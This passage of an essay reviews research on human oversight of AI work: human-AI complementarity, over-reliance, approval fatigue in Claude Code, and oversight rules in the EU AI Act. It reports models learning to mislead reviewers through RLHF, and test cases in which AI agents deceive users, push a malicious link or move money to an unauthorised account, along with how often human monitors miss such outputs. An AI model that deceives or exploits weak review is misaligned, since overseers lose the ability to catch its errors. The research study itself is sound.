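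Adding checks can create new problems. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control system in case one failed. The control software worked perfectly in flight tests, and every software problem came from the extra system that managed the two versions. An office that adds a second AI to check the first, and a third to settle their disagreements, can expect some errors to come from that arrangement.

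This is a good reason to assign responsibility for the whole, as the proposal does, but it doesn't show that the responsibility should go to a person rather than an AI.

### Do people combine evidence better than AI?

People are often bad at accounting for overlap between reports, even when they have all the information they need. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate an unknown number from several reports. In one round, four computers produced the estimates 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Participants saw the 12 itself, but they saw each of the other estimates only after it had been averaged with the 12, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Anyone who understood this could recover the original estimates. Averaging the four visible numbers instead gives about 9.9, because the 12 counts too heavily.

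Enke and Zimmermann scored full correction as 0 and simple averaging as 1. The median score was 0.68, compared with 0.05 for a group that received the four estimates separately. Tripling the payment for accuracy made almost no difference (0.65), and people didn't improve over ten rounds. The median fell to 0 in a simpler version of the task, so complexity seems to be a large part of the problem, which is discouraging for an official with 400 studies. In an earlier version of the work, Enke and Zimmermann found the same tendency when people read two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts of German economic growth.

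AI advice can make this worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. An official who read the main rat trials last year and now reads an AI summary of the same trials may feel twice as sure, although the summary adds no new evidence. In the model, advice that contains new information can still lead to worse decisions if the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of that information. When the AI's information overlaps moderately with the person's, a weak AI does harm and a strong enough one helps. When the overlap is high, it is better for either the person or the AI to decide alone. This result is theoretical and assumes that people don't learn to use the advice better.

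The best current models do this arithmetic almost perfectly. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four commercial models 2,976 problems with two sources and three reports from each. Each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. At one intermediate level of dependence, three agreeing reports from a source carried as much evidence as 1.702 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them at 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 1.702.

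Smaller models did much worse. When the three reports were exact copies, and so should have counted as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the starting probability. Shao and colleagues then tried telling the models to count each source once, as a careful official might. This instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies but made Opus and Sol less accurate when reports from one source were in fact independent.

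These experiments gave people and models different problems, so they don't compare the two directly. Every problem also included a description of how the evidence overlapped. If an office already has that information, a strong model will probably combine the evidence better than a person would. In the pesticide case, though, somebody first has to discover that 30 studies used the same laboratory, or that ten depend on a doubtful assumption about rats.

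An AI integrator is especially prone to missing a mistaken assumption behind the subtasks, because it may share that assumption with the AI that did them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different language models tend to make the same mistakes, and that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models and those from the same developer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model more readily adopts an outside error when it matches an answer the model already found plausible. If copies of one model both extract and combine the data, the errors that reach the integrator are most likely to be ones it already finds plausible.

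A person has a different background and may find the same assumption odd. They can also phone the laboratory, although an agent with the right permissions could do that too. The difference in background is probably the best argument for a human integrator, but it still rests on a guess about which errors people and agents notice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing it by having non-experts and agents work in different kinds of teams on research projects that finished too recently for the models to know the results.

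## Do people with the final say correct the AI's mistakes?

The best argument for a human integrator is that a person might notice errors that another AI would share. Recent experiments suggest that people do notice some. Paid raters with no special expertise correctly answered about a third of the questions that a strong model got wrong. But they also missed many questions that the model got right, and raters who saw AI answers corrected fewer of the model's errors. Most of this evidence comes from people answering single questions, so it is only indirect evidence about experts who combine the results of many subtasks.

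### Combinations of people and AI up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so the analysis largely tests giving people the final say.

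Vaccaro and colleagues looked for complementarity, meaning that people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They measured it with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores, making experiments with different measures comparable. On average, people and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two (95 per cent confidence interval 0.39 to 0.07 below). The combination scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, although there were signs that journals had favoured experiments in which AI helped. AI usually improved people's work, but an office that cared only about the measured score would usually have done better using the stronger of the two alone.

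The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One research team in the collection used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People who sorted photographs of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, still below the AI's 73 per cent alone.

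Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, giving people the final say improves accuracy least on tasks where AI outperforms them, and there are more such tasks each year.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. But only 34 of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain was small enough to be chance. The pesticide official does both kinds of task, writing an assessment of 400 studies and choosing between a few options on renewing the approval.

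Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Vaccaro and colleagues think such designs deserve more attention than explanations or confidence scores, neither of which made a significant difference. All of the experiments predate the agents offices could use today.

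### Opportunity and risk

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use two quantities that make the effect of a human final say easier to calculate. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of questions that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong. The risk, R, is the share that the person gets wrong and the AI gets right. If the person's answer replaces the AI's every time, then

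$$P(\text{final answer right})=P(\text{AI right})+\Omega-R$$

because the person repairs the errors in Ω and spoils the correct answers in R. Accuracy rises only if the opportunity is larger than the risk.

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters in July and August 2026. The raters answered 3,957 questions from eight datasets, most of them related to supervising AI. Some raters had to decide whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. At least three people answered each question in each version of the study, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

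Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3 per cent of the questions. Unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent, and the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent. Always using the human answer would therefore have been right on 62.5 per cent (65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5), slightly worse than using Sonnet alone. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0 per cent (65.3 + 12.7).

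People with the final say don't normally replace every answer. Suppose they make half of the available corrections but only a fifth of the available mistakes. Accuracy then rises by about 3 percentage points (0.5 × 12.7 − 0.2 × 15.5), even though they have more chances to introduce mistakes than to correct them. To do this, they have to recognise when their own answer is better than the AI's. Shi and colleagues tried to automate that choice with rules based on how confident the model and the raters were. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the model and the raters.

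Correcting the AI's mistakes can raise accuracy by no more than the AI's error rate, so people can add less as AI improves. If the AI misreads 8 of the 400 pesticide studies, corrections can raise accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. An official who corrects 4 of those errors but wrongly changes 1 per cent of the other 392 figures introduces about 4 new errors, and the spreadsheet is no more accurate than before.

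Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a safety check should give more weight to errors that do more harm. If letting a bad result through does $c$ times as much harm as overruling a good one, replacing the AI's answers with the person's is worthwhile when $c\,\Omega>R$. With Sonnet's figures, $c$ only has to be a little over 1.2. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about medicine and bail decisions, where involving people may be worthwhile even if they lower average accuracy, as long as they prevent rare, very harmful errors.

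People prevent the most serious errors on some tasks but not others. On one group of household robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, which is a nuisance but probably worth accepting to block the unsafe ones. When raters judged reports from an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, they correctly cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet had flagged as deceptive and wrongly flagged 2 that it had cleared. But they missed 4 deceptive reports that Sonnet caught, and caught none that it missed. Giving people the final say on those reports would have improved accuracy but let more deception through.

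A second AI would have been less useful than the raters. Shi and colleagues compared Sonnet with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found a correlation of 0.60 between the questions the two models got right, compared with 0.41 between people and either model. On the questions set aside for testing, always choosing the correct answer when either model gave it would have produced 74.9 per cent accuracy. Doing the same with one model and people would have produced 78.1 to 79.1 per cent. People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. This is the most direct evidence so far that a human integrator would catch errors that an AI integrator would also make.

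The opportunity to correct the AI's mistakes is probably not as large in ordinary work, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for AI. They rejected datasets on which a test model was right at least 70 per cent of the time. Some apparent corrections may also reflect errors in the answer key, which only had to be 90 per cent correct.

### After people have seen the AI's work

The raters in those comparisons had not seen any AI output. An integrator sees the AI's work and may over-rely on it, accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong.

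Shi and colleagues also collected answers from raters who had one of two kinds of AI help. Some saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument, in random order and without Sonnet's ranking. For others, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest blank. These raters could edit Gemini's answers and fill in the blanks.

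On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20.6 per cent for people who had seen the candidates. On questions that Gemini got wrong, people were right 36.2 per cent of the time without help and 21.8 per cent with the subtasks. When the models were right, people did better with help than without it, by 7.3 points with the candidates and 11.5 points with the subtasks.

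| Model and form of help | AI alone | Opportunity | Risk | People's accuracy | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 62.5% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet, candidate answers | 65.3% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 61.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemini, no help | 63.4% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% | 76.6% |
| Gemini, subtasks | 63.4% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 64.5% | 71.4% |

With subtasks, people did slightly better than Gemini alone, because the risk fell further than the opportunity. But they corrected 22 per cent of Gemini's errors instead of 36 per cent, which made them a much weaker safety check. An office that looked only at accuracy would miss this and conclude that the help had worked. When detailed plans for a household robot were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and to 84.9 per cent with subtasks.

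Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. In some cases Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. Of the raters who picked from the list in those cases, only 11 per cent chose the right answer on a set of questions about deception, and 16 per cent on a set about which of two replies a user had preferred.

Raters had less to do than the design suggests. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it filled in all of them. Raters were mostly reviewing a model's work, as the pesticide official would be with 400 completed extractions.

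In one of two failures that Shi and colleagues describe, raters were asked which of two replies a user had preferred. All three unaided raters chose the right one. Gemini split the question into parts, such as which reply was more empathetic, and its answers favoured the wrong reply, which all three raters then chose. The same model had written all the subtasks and already favoured that reply, so they were not the separate reasons they appeared to be.

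In the other example, raters had to identify a Danish film director from the gaps between his birth year and those of a Danish musician and a Danish film producer. Gemini's own final answer was correct, but the three raters saw only the pieces, not that answer, and all of them got it wrong. Each started from a different person that Gemini had supplied and reached a different wrong director. One had the right name among the pieces in the first round but had abandoned it by the second.

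It isn't entirely clear how often the raters integrated the answers themselves. In the study's description of the method, Gemini integrates the answers for the rater to review, but in its account of the Danish question, the raters reach the conclusion themselves. Gemini chose the subtasks in both descriptions.

The evidence for the fall in corrections is also weaker than a randomized experiment would provide. Shi and colleagues ran the versions with and without help as separate studies, have no record of assigning people at random, and warn that the comparisons are observational. The raters who received help may therefore have differed from those who did not. But less able or less careful raters should have done worse on all the questions, and these raters did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as one would expect if they were following the AI. Part of the effect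 may come from poor advice, since the versions of Sonnet and Gemini that helped raters could not search the web, while the versions they were compared with could on two of the datasets.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured over-reliance in an earlier study with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and unaided people 49.9 per cent. People correctly answered a question the model got wrong in only 8.9 per cent of cases, which implies that they missed one the model got right in about 28 per cent. Giving people the final say would be worthwhile only if missing an AI error were about three times as bad as overruling a correct answer.

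On 122 of the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, other participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. When the model was right, they were 17.4 points more accurate than unaided people. When it was wrong, the difference was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

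In this study, seeing the AI's answers didn't make people worse at correcting it, but it didn't clearly make them better either. People over-relied on AI in both studies, but only the later one suggests that AI help can leave people correcting fewer errors than they would without it. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues used only questions on which the model had low confidence, while the later study included many that the models got wrong with high confidence.

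### When AI divides the question and combines the answers

Xu and colleagues also tested subtask delegation on the same 122 questions. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them, and gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. A participant had to answer any subtask that scored below 0.8 and could change the other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. Across the wider study, the model produced an average of 8.9 subtasks per question and sent about a fifth of them to people.

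| Type of question | Questions | Right: people unaided | Right: AI alone | Right: subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require web searches | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long reading passages | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench (mostly reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
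| Deception by an AI assistant | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Delegation helped on questions made of separate facts. For example, to identify a politician who joined a council in the same year as two other events, one can look up each event separately and compare the dates. The model often had low confidence in one of the facts, and a person could search for it. Delegation also did better than unaided people on the reading passages, but the model sent people only about 0.5 per cent of those subtasks and did nearly all of the work itself. The gains over unaided people on Humanity's Last Exam and on the factual questions each come from two questions.

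Delegation got all 17 deception questions wrong. Each was a yes-or-no question about whether an assistant's behaviour was suspicious, so guessing would have got about half of them right. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another, an agent had moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It was confident about all 14, so it sent none to people. In both cases, none of the subtasks was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

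Xu and colleagues examined 306 questions about deception and found that an AI model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. An official deciding which AI results to check therefore can't assume that the low-confidence ones are more likely to be wrong.

The science questions had a different problem. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond was 41.7 percentage points lower than for unaided people, though the sample was small, with one right answer out of 12 instead of six. Most of the questions required satisfying several technical constraints at once, such as working out a molecule's structure from measurements and its symmetry. On some, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9, asked people nothing, and reached the wrong conclusion.

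Chemists might have noticed those mistakes, but the participants were lay raters. The numbers for each type of question are also very small. Across the full test set, the best combination of people and AI beat GPT-5-mini by 0.4 points, and Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

In this study, the AI divided the questions and combined the answers, while people did some of the subtasks. That is close to the reverse of the proposal, so the study doesn't test it directly. A human integrator who had read the gardening conversation and knew the question would probably have noticed that ten answers about weeds and cats didn't address it. That is a reason to want a human integrator, but the study had none, so it can't show how well one would do.

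The later study by Shi and colleagues suggests that a better split can avoid the failure on deception. They had Gemini state the overall objective first and explain how each subtask related to it. On SHADE-Arena, a deception dataset that both studies used, people who received these subtasks were right 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 61 per cent for unaided people. Gemini alone also scored 71.7 per cent, so this result does not show that people added anything. The studies also used different models, which could account for some of the improvement over the earlier study.

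### Researchers checking published studies

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested experts in a randomised experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published paper in economics, political science or psychology. Teams had to reproduce selected results from the original data and code, look for errors, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up).

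Some teams could not use AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. People in the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the paper, the code or the data. They had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance.

| Result | People only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
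| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results and proposed checks about as well as the people-only teams, but no faster. They also found fewer than half as many major errors, which Brodeur and colleagues define as errors that could affect the paper's claims. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in minor errors could well be.

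One possible explanation is that a team reproducing a result can tell it has succeeded when its number matches the paper's, while a team looking for errors has no such signal and has to notice, for example, that the code defines a variable differently from the article. An integrator also has to notice a missing study or a doubtful assumption without such a signal, so the drop in major errors found is probably more relevant to the proposal than the similar rates of reproduction.

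The AI-assisted teams also seem to have divided the work roughly as the proposal recommends. In focus groups the following year, participants from those teams said they had given ChatGPT small jobs, such as writing routine code and locating files, and had kept control of the concepts. If that is accurate, experts who delegated subtasks and integrated the results themselves still missed serious errors that similar experts found without AI. However, the focus groups included only 11 people from AI-assisted teams, who already knew the main results. The teams had also chosen this division themselves, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the division from the effect of having ChatGPT.

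It is also uncertain whether over-reliance caused the drop. Within the AI-assisted group, teams that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors than teams that used it more, though the difference could be due to chance. Teams with more experience with AI seemed to find errors faster. Participants received co-authorship regardless of their results and no payment for doing well, so some may have put in less effort when they had an AI to help.

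The experiment ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and Brodeur and colleagues published the results in May 2026. They call the 37 per cent reproduction rate a lower bound on what AI could do. Current agents can run code for hours and would almost certainly do much better. It is harder to predict how AI-assisted experts would do now. A stronger model would find more of the errors itself, but the errors it missed would probably also be harder for people to find.

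None of the studies by Brodeur, Xu and Shi and their colleagues had people divide the task, AI do the subtasks and people combine the results. An experiment with this arrangement could recruit experts and plant two kinds of error in the material. Some errors would be inside a single subtask, such as a misread dose. Others would appear only when someone compared the results, such as 30 studies that relied on the same faulty laboratory. One randomly chosen group of experts would receive the AI's subtask results, and another would do all the work themselves. The difference in how many planted errors the two groups stopped would measure the proposal's effect on safety much more directly than any of these studies.

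## When does the human integrate in name only?

An official can read the AI's results, combine them and sign the assessment without having much effect on what it concludes, and the signature won't show this. The AI may have selected what the official sees, or produced so much that the official approves it out of habit. Training may have made the AI's weak work look convincing. An official who no longer does the extractions may not know enough to judge them, and one who does notice a problem may have no power to fix it.

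### Choosing between plans the AI wrote

When an AI divides the problem or summarises the results, the official works with the considerations the AI selected. Having the AI offer several plans for the official to choose from gives the official real influence only if people can recognise a good plan by reading it.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell which of two plans will help them more. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions, listing the steps but not the answers. The 126 participants said which plan they thought would help more, then were randomly assigned one of the two to follow, with a calculator or a web search and a limit of 180 seconds. A plan counted as more helpful if people using it answered faster and were more often right first time, after adjusting for differences in skill.

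Over 4,388 attempts, the plan most people preferred was the more helpful one 52 per cent of the time in maths and 56 per cent in trivia, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People couldn't pick well for themselves either, since they were about as fast and accurate with the plan they rejected as with the one they preferred.

In one question, people had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers per game. One plan was to work with totals and divide by the number of games at the end, and the other was to start from the average score per game. Most people preferred the first plan, but only 30 per cent of those who used it were right first time, while everyone who used the second was.

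People tended to prefer shorter plans and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Some flaws appeared only when people used the plans. People preferred a step to find the director Andrew Stanton's "biggest box office hit" over one to find his major films, but it led five of them to a page about *John Carter*, which was a flop.

The questions were short, and the models are now old. A pesticide expert should be better than the participants at comparing two plans for assessing a pesticide. However, the participants could find out within three minutes whether a plan worked, while an official might wait years. Choosing between two plans also can't restore a consideration that both left out.

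### Approving by habit

Splitting work into small pieces makes each piece easier to check but increases the number of checks. An official with two eight-hour days to review 400 summaries can spend 2.4 minutes on each, which leaves no time to think about how they fit together.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless.

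A better test is how people respond to a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89.0 per cent. Testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with this classifier. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful. But low stakes explain the testers' low refusal rate better than they explain why that rate fell during the session.

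Users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, a far higher share than of its individual requests. They may pay more attention to a decision that comes up less often and affects the whole project. An integrator who makes a few substantial decisions will probably stay more alert than one who approves 400 results. But the maths and trivia results suggest that rejecting a plan doesn't show good judgement about plans.

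### Output that wins approval

Developers often train models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and this can reinforce whatever made wrong answers convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After training, the models' answers were approved more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Some of the programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

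Training the models for approval was enough to make their output deceptive without anyone asking for it, at least when the judges had little time. An official with 2.4 minutes per summary has even less time than those judges had.

Balepur and colleagues later found a related problem in reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. They gave six reward models the same pairs of plans. In trivia, the models' choices matched people's preferences 60 to 66 per cent of the time but matched the plan that actually helped only 51 to 53 per cent. Training on those scores would favour plans that look useful. The difference was much smaller in maths, and the researchers didn't train a model on the scores, so the study supports part of Wen's explanation but doesn't repeat the experiment.

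Because the AI has learned to please reviewers, a clear and confident summary from it is weaker evidence of good work than the same summary from a writer who hasn't. Checking the original studies helps the integrator more than rereading the summary.

### Losing touch with the parts

In the pesticide office, the first official to integrate AI results may have spent 20 years extracting data by hand, and so know which laboratories report doses in odd units and which kinds of trial tend to miss liver damage. A successor who has only seen the AI's spreadsheet might not know these things.

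The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that taking over a process from an automatic controller requires skills that fade without practice and knowledge that people build up by acting and seeing what happens. At the time, plants relied on former manual operators to monitor the machines, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills.

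Operators also need a feel for what the process is doing now, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system lacks this feel and must act on minimal information.

Having a person watch the machine isn't a reliable safeguard, because even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. Bainbridge added that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the person monitoring it has an "impossible task", since they can't reliably tell which decisions to accept.

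Not all of this applies to an integrator, who has weeks to think, while a plant operator may have seconds. The loss of background knowledge probably does apply, because more time is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how people acquire such knowledge. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to do two tasks with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the programmers had used before. Participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

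The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, but the paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find and explain errors. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them how. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be chance.

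Results varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
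| Repeatedly had the AI debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so we can't conclude from the table that the approach caused the score. Still, the people who relied on AI to check their code scored worst, which is worrying for an integrator who has the AI verify its own results. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because composing a question at least makes people think about the task.

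The experiment tested what beginners learn in an hour, so it doesn't show whether experts lose skills over years. Longer-term evidence is mostly correlational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. A pattern in their practice records that might reflect AI use was associated with slower improvement, except among people linked to two elite contests. This may be because qualifying selects people who use AI to support practice rather than replace it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments repeatedly find that people perform better while using AI but show flat or lower ability without it afterwards, though the outcome depends on how they use it. This doesn't prove that AI is eroding skills at scale, because data from everyday use shows what people produce but rarely what they learn.

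Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The pesticide official could personally extract the data from 20 of the 400 studies. That would preserve some of the official's skill and provide a check on the AI's extractions.

### Blame without control

Bainbridge thought the operator of an automated plant had one of the worst kinds of job, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to develop the skills the responsibility required. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control.

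The person nearest the machine may also take the blame for decisions made higher up. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, could have braked but had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber, which had designed the operator's job, cut the crew from two people to one and done too little to keep operators attentive. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

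An office can take away an official's control over a decision without changing the official's title. Suppose an official reviewing a pesticide can accept the AI's assessment with one click, but rejecting it requires a written justification, a meeting and a missed deadline. The official is formally able to overrule the AI but will rarely do it, and remains responsible if the pesticide turns out to be harmful. Fear of punishment may also keep the official from reporting near misses, which the office needs to know about.

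### Giving people what is left over

Engineers have long divided work by listing what people do better and what machines do better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces this approach to a 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Critics later called it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013) describes a cruder version, the left-over principle, as mechanising whatever one can and leaving the rest to people. Bainbridge objected that this may leave people with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate.

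Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, made a more general criticism of lists that sort tasks by whether people or machines do them better. They argued that dividing work this way fails because automation changes the work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They thought designers should ask instead how to make people and automation "get along together".

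This criticism partly applies to the proposal. Its supporters reserve integration for people on purpose, not because it is left over. But they assume integration stays the same job when AI takes over the extractions, and Bainbridge's argument suggests it gets harder. An office that leaves integration to people only because models are still bad at it is fully following the left-over principle.

One way to apply Dekker and Woods's advice is to design the AI's part around what the integrator needs. The AI might link its results to the original tables, mark the studies it found ambiguous, and deliver the results in batches while there is still time to change the question. This would be somewhat less efficient, but the official would learn what the evidence looks like before judging it.

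### Laws that require a human overseer

In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it anyway makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms do. Green proposed that agencies should instead have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

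In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector AI policy.

Unaided raters in the recent experiments corrected about a third of a strong model's errors, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what an agency would have done without an oversight rule. The rule did harm if the agency would otherwise have rejected a bad algorithm, but even a weak rule may have helped if the agency would have used the algorithm without human review.

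Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further than asking for a signature. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable an overseer to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency towards over-reliance
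- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

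The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The pesticide office's extraction tool probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because the Act's list focuses on areas such as employment, education and policing.

Article 14 addresses several ways oversight can become nominal. It covers over-reliance directly, and the power to override the system would help an official who had been taking the blame without having control. But it sets no minimum share of errors the overseer must catch. A provider could supply a stop button and training on automation bias, and the overseer could still miss 86 per cent of dangerous outputs, as Anthropic's testers did.

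### Is a weak check better than none?

A supporter of the proposal could accept all this and still want a person to sign, because even a poor check might deter misconduct, slow things down or leave a record.

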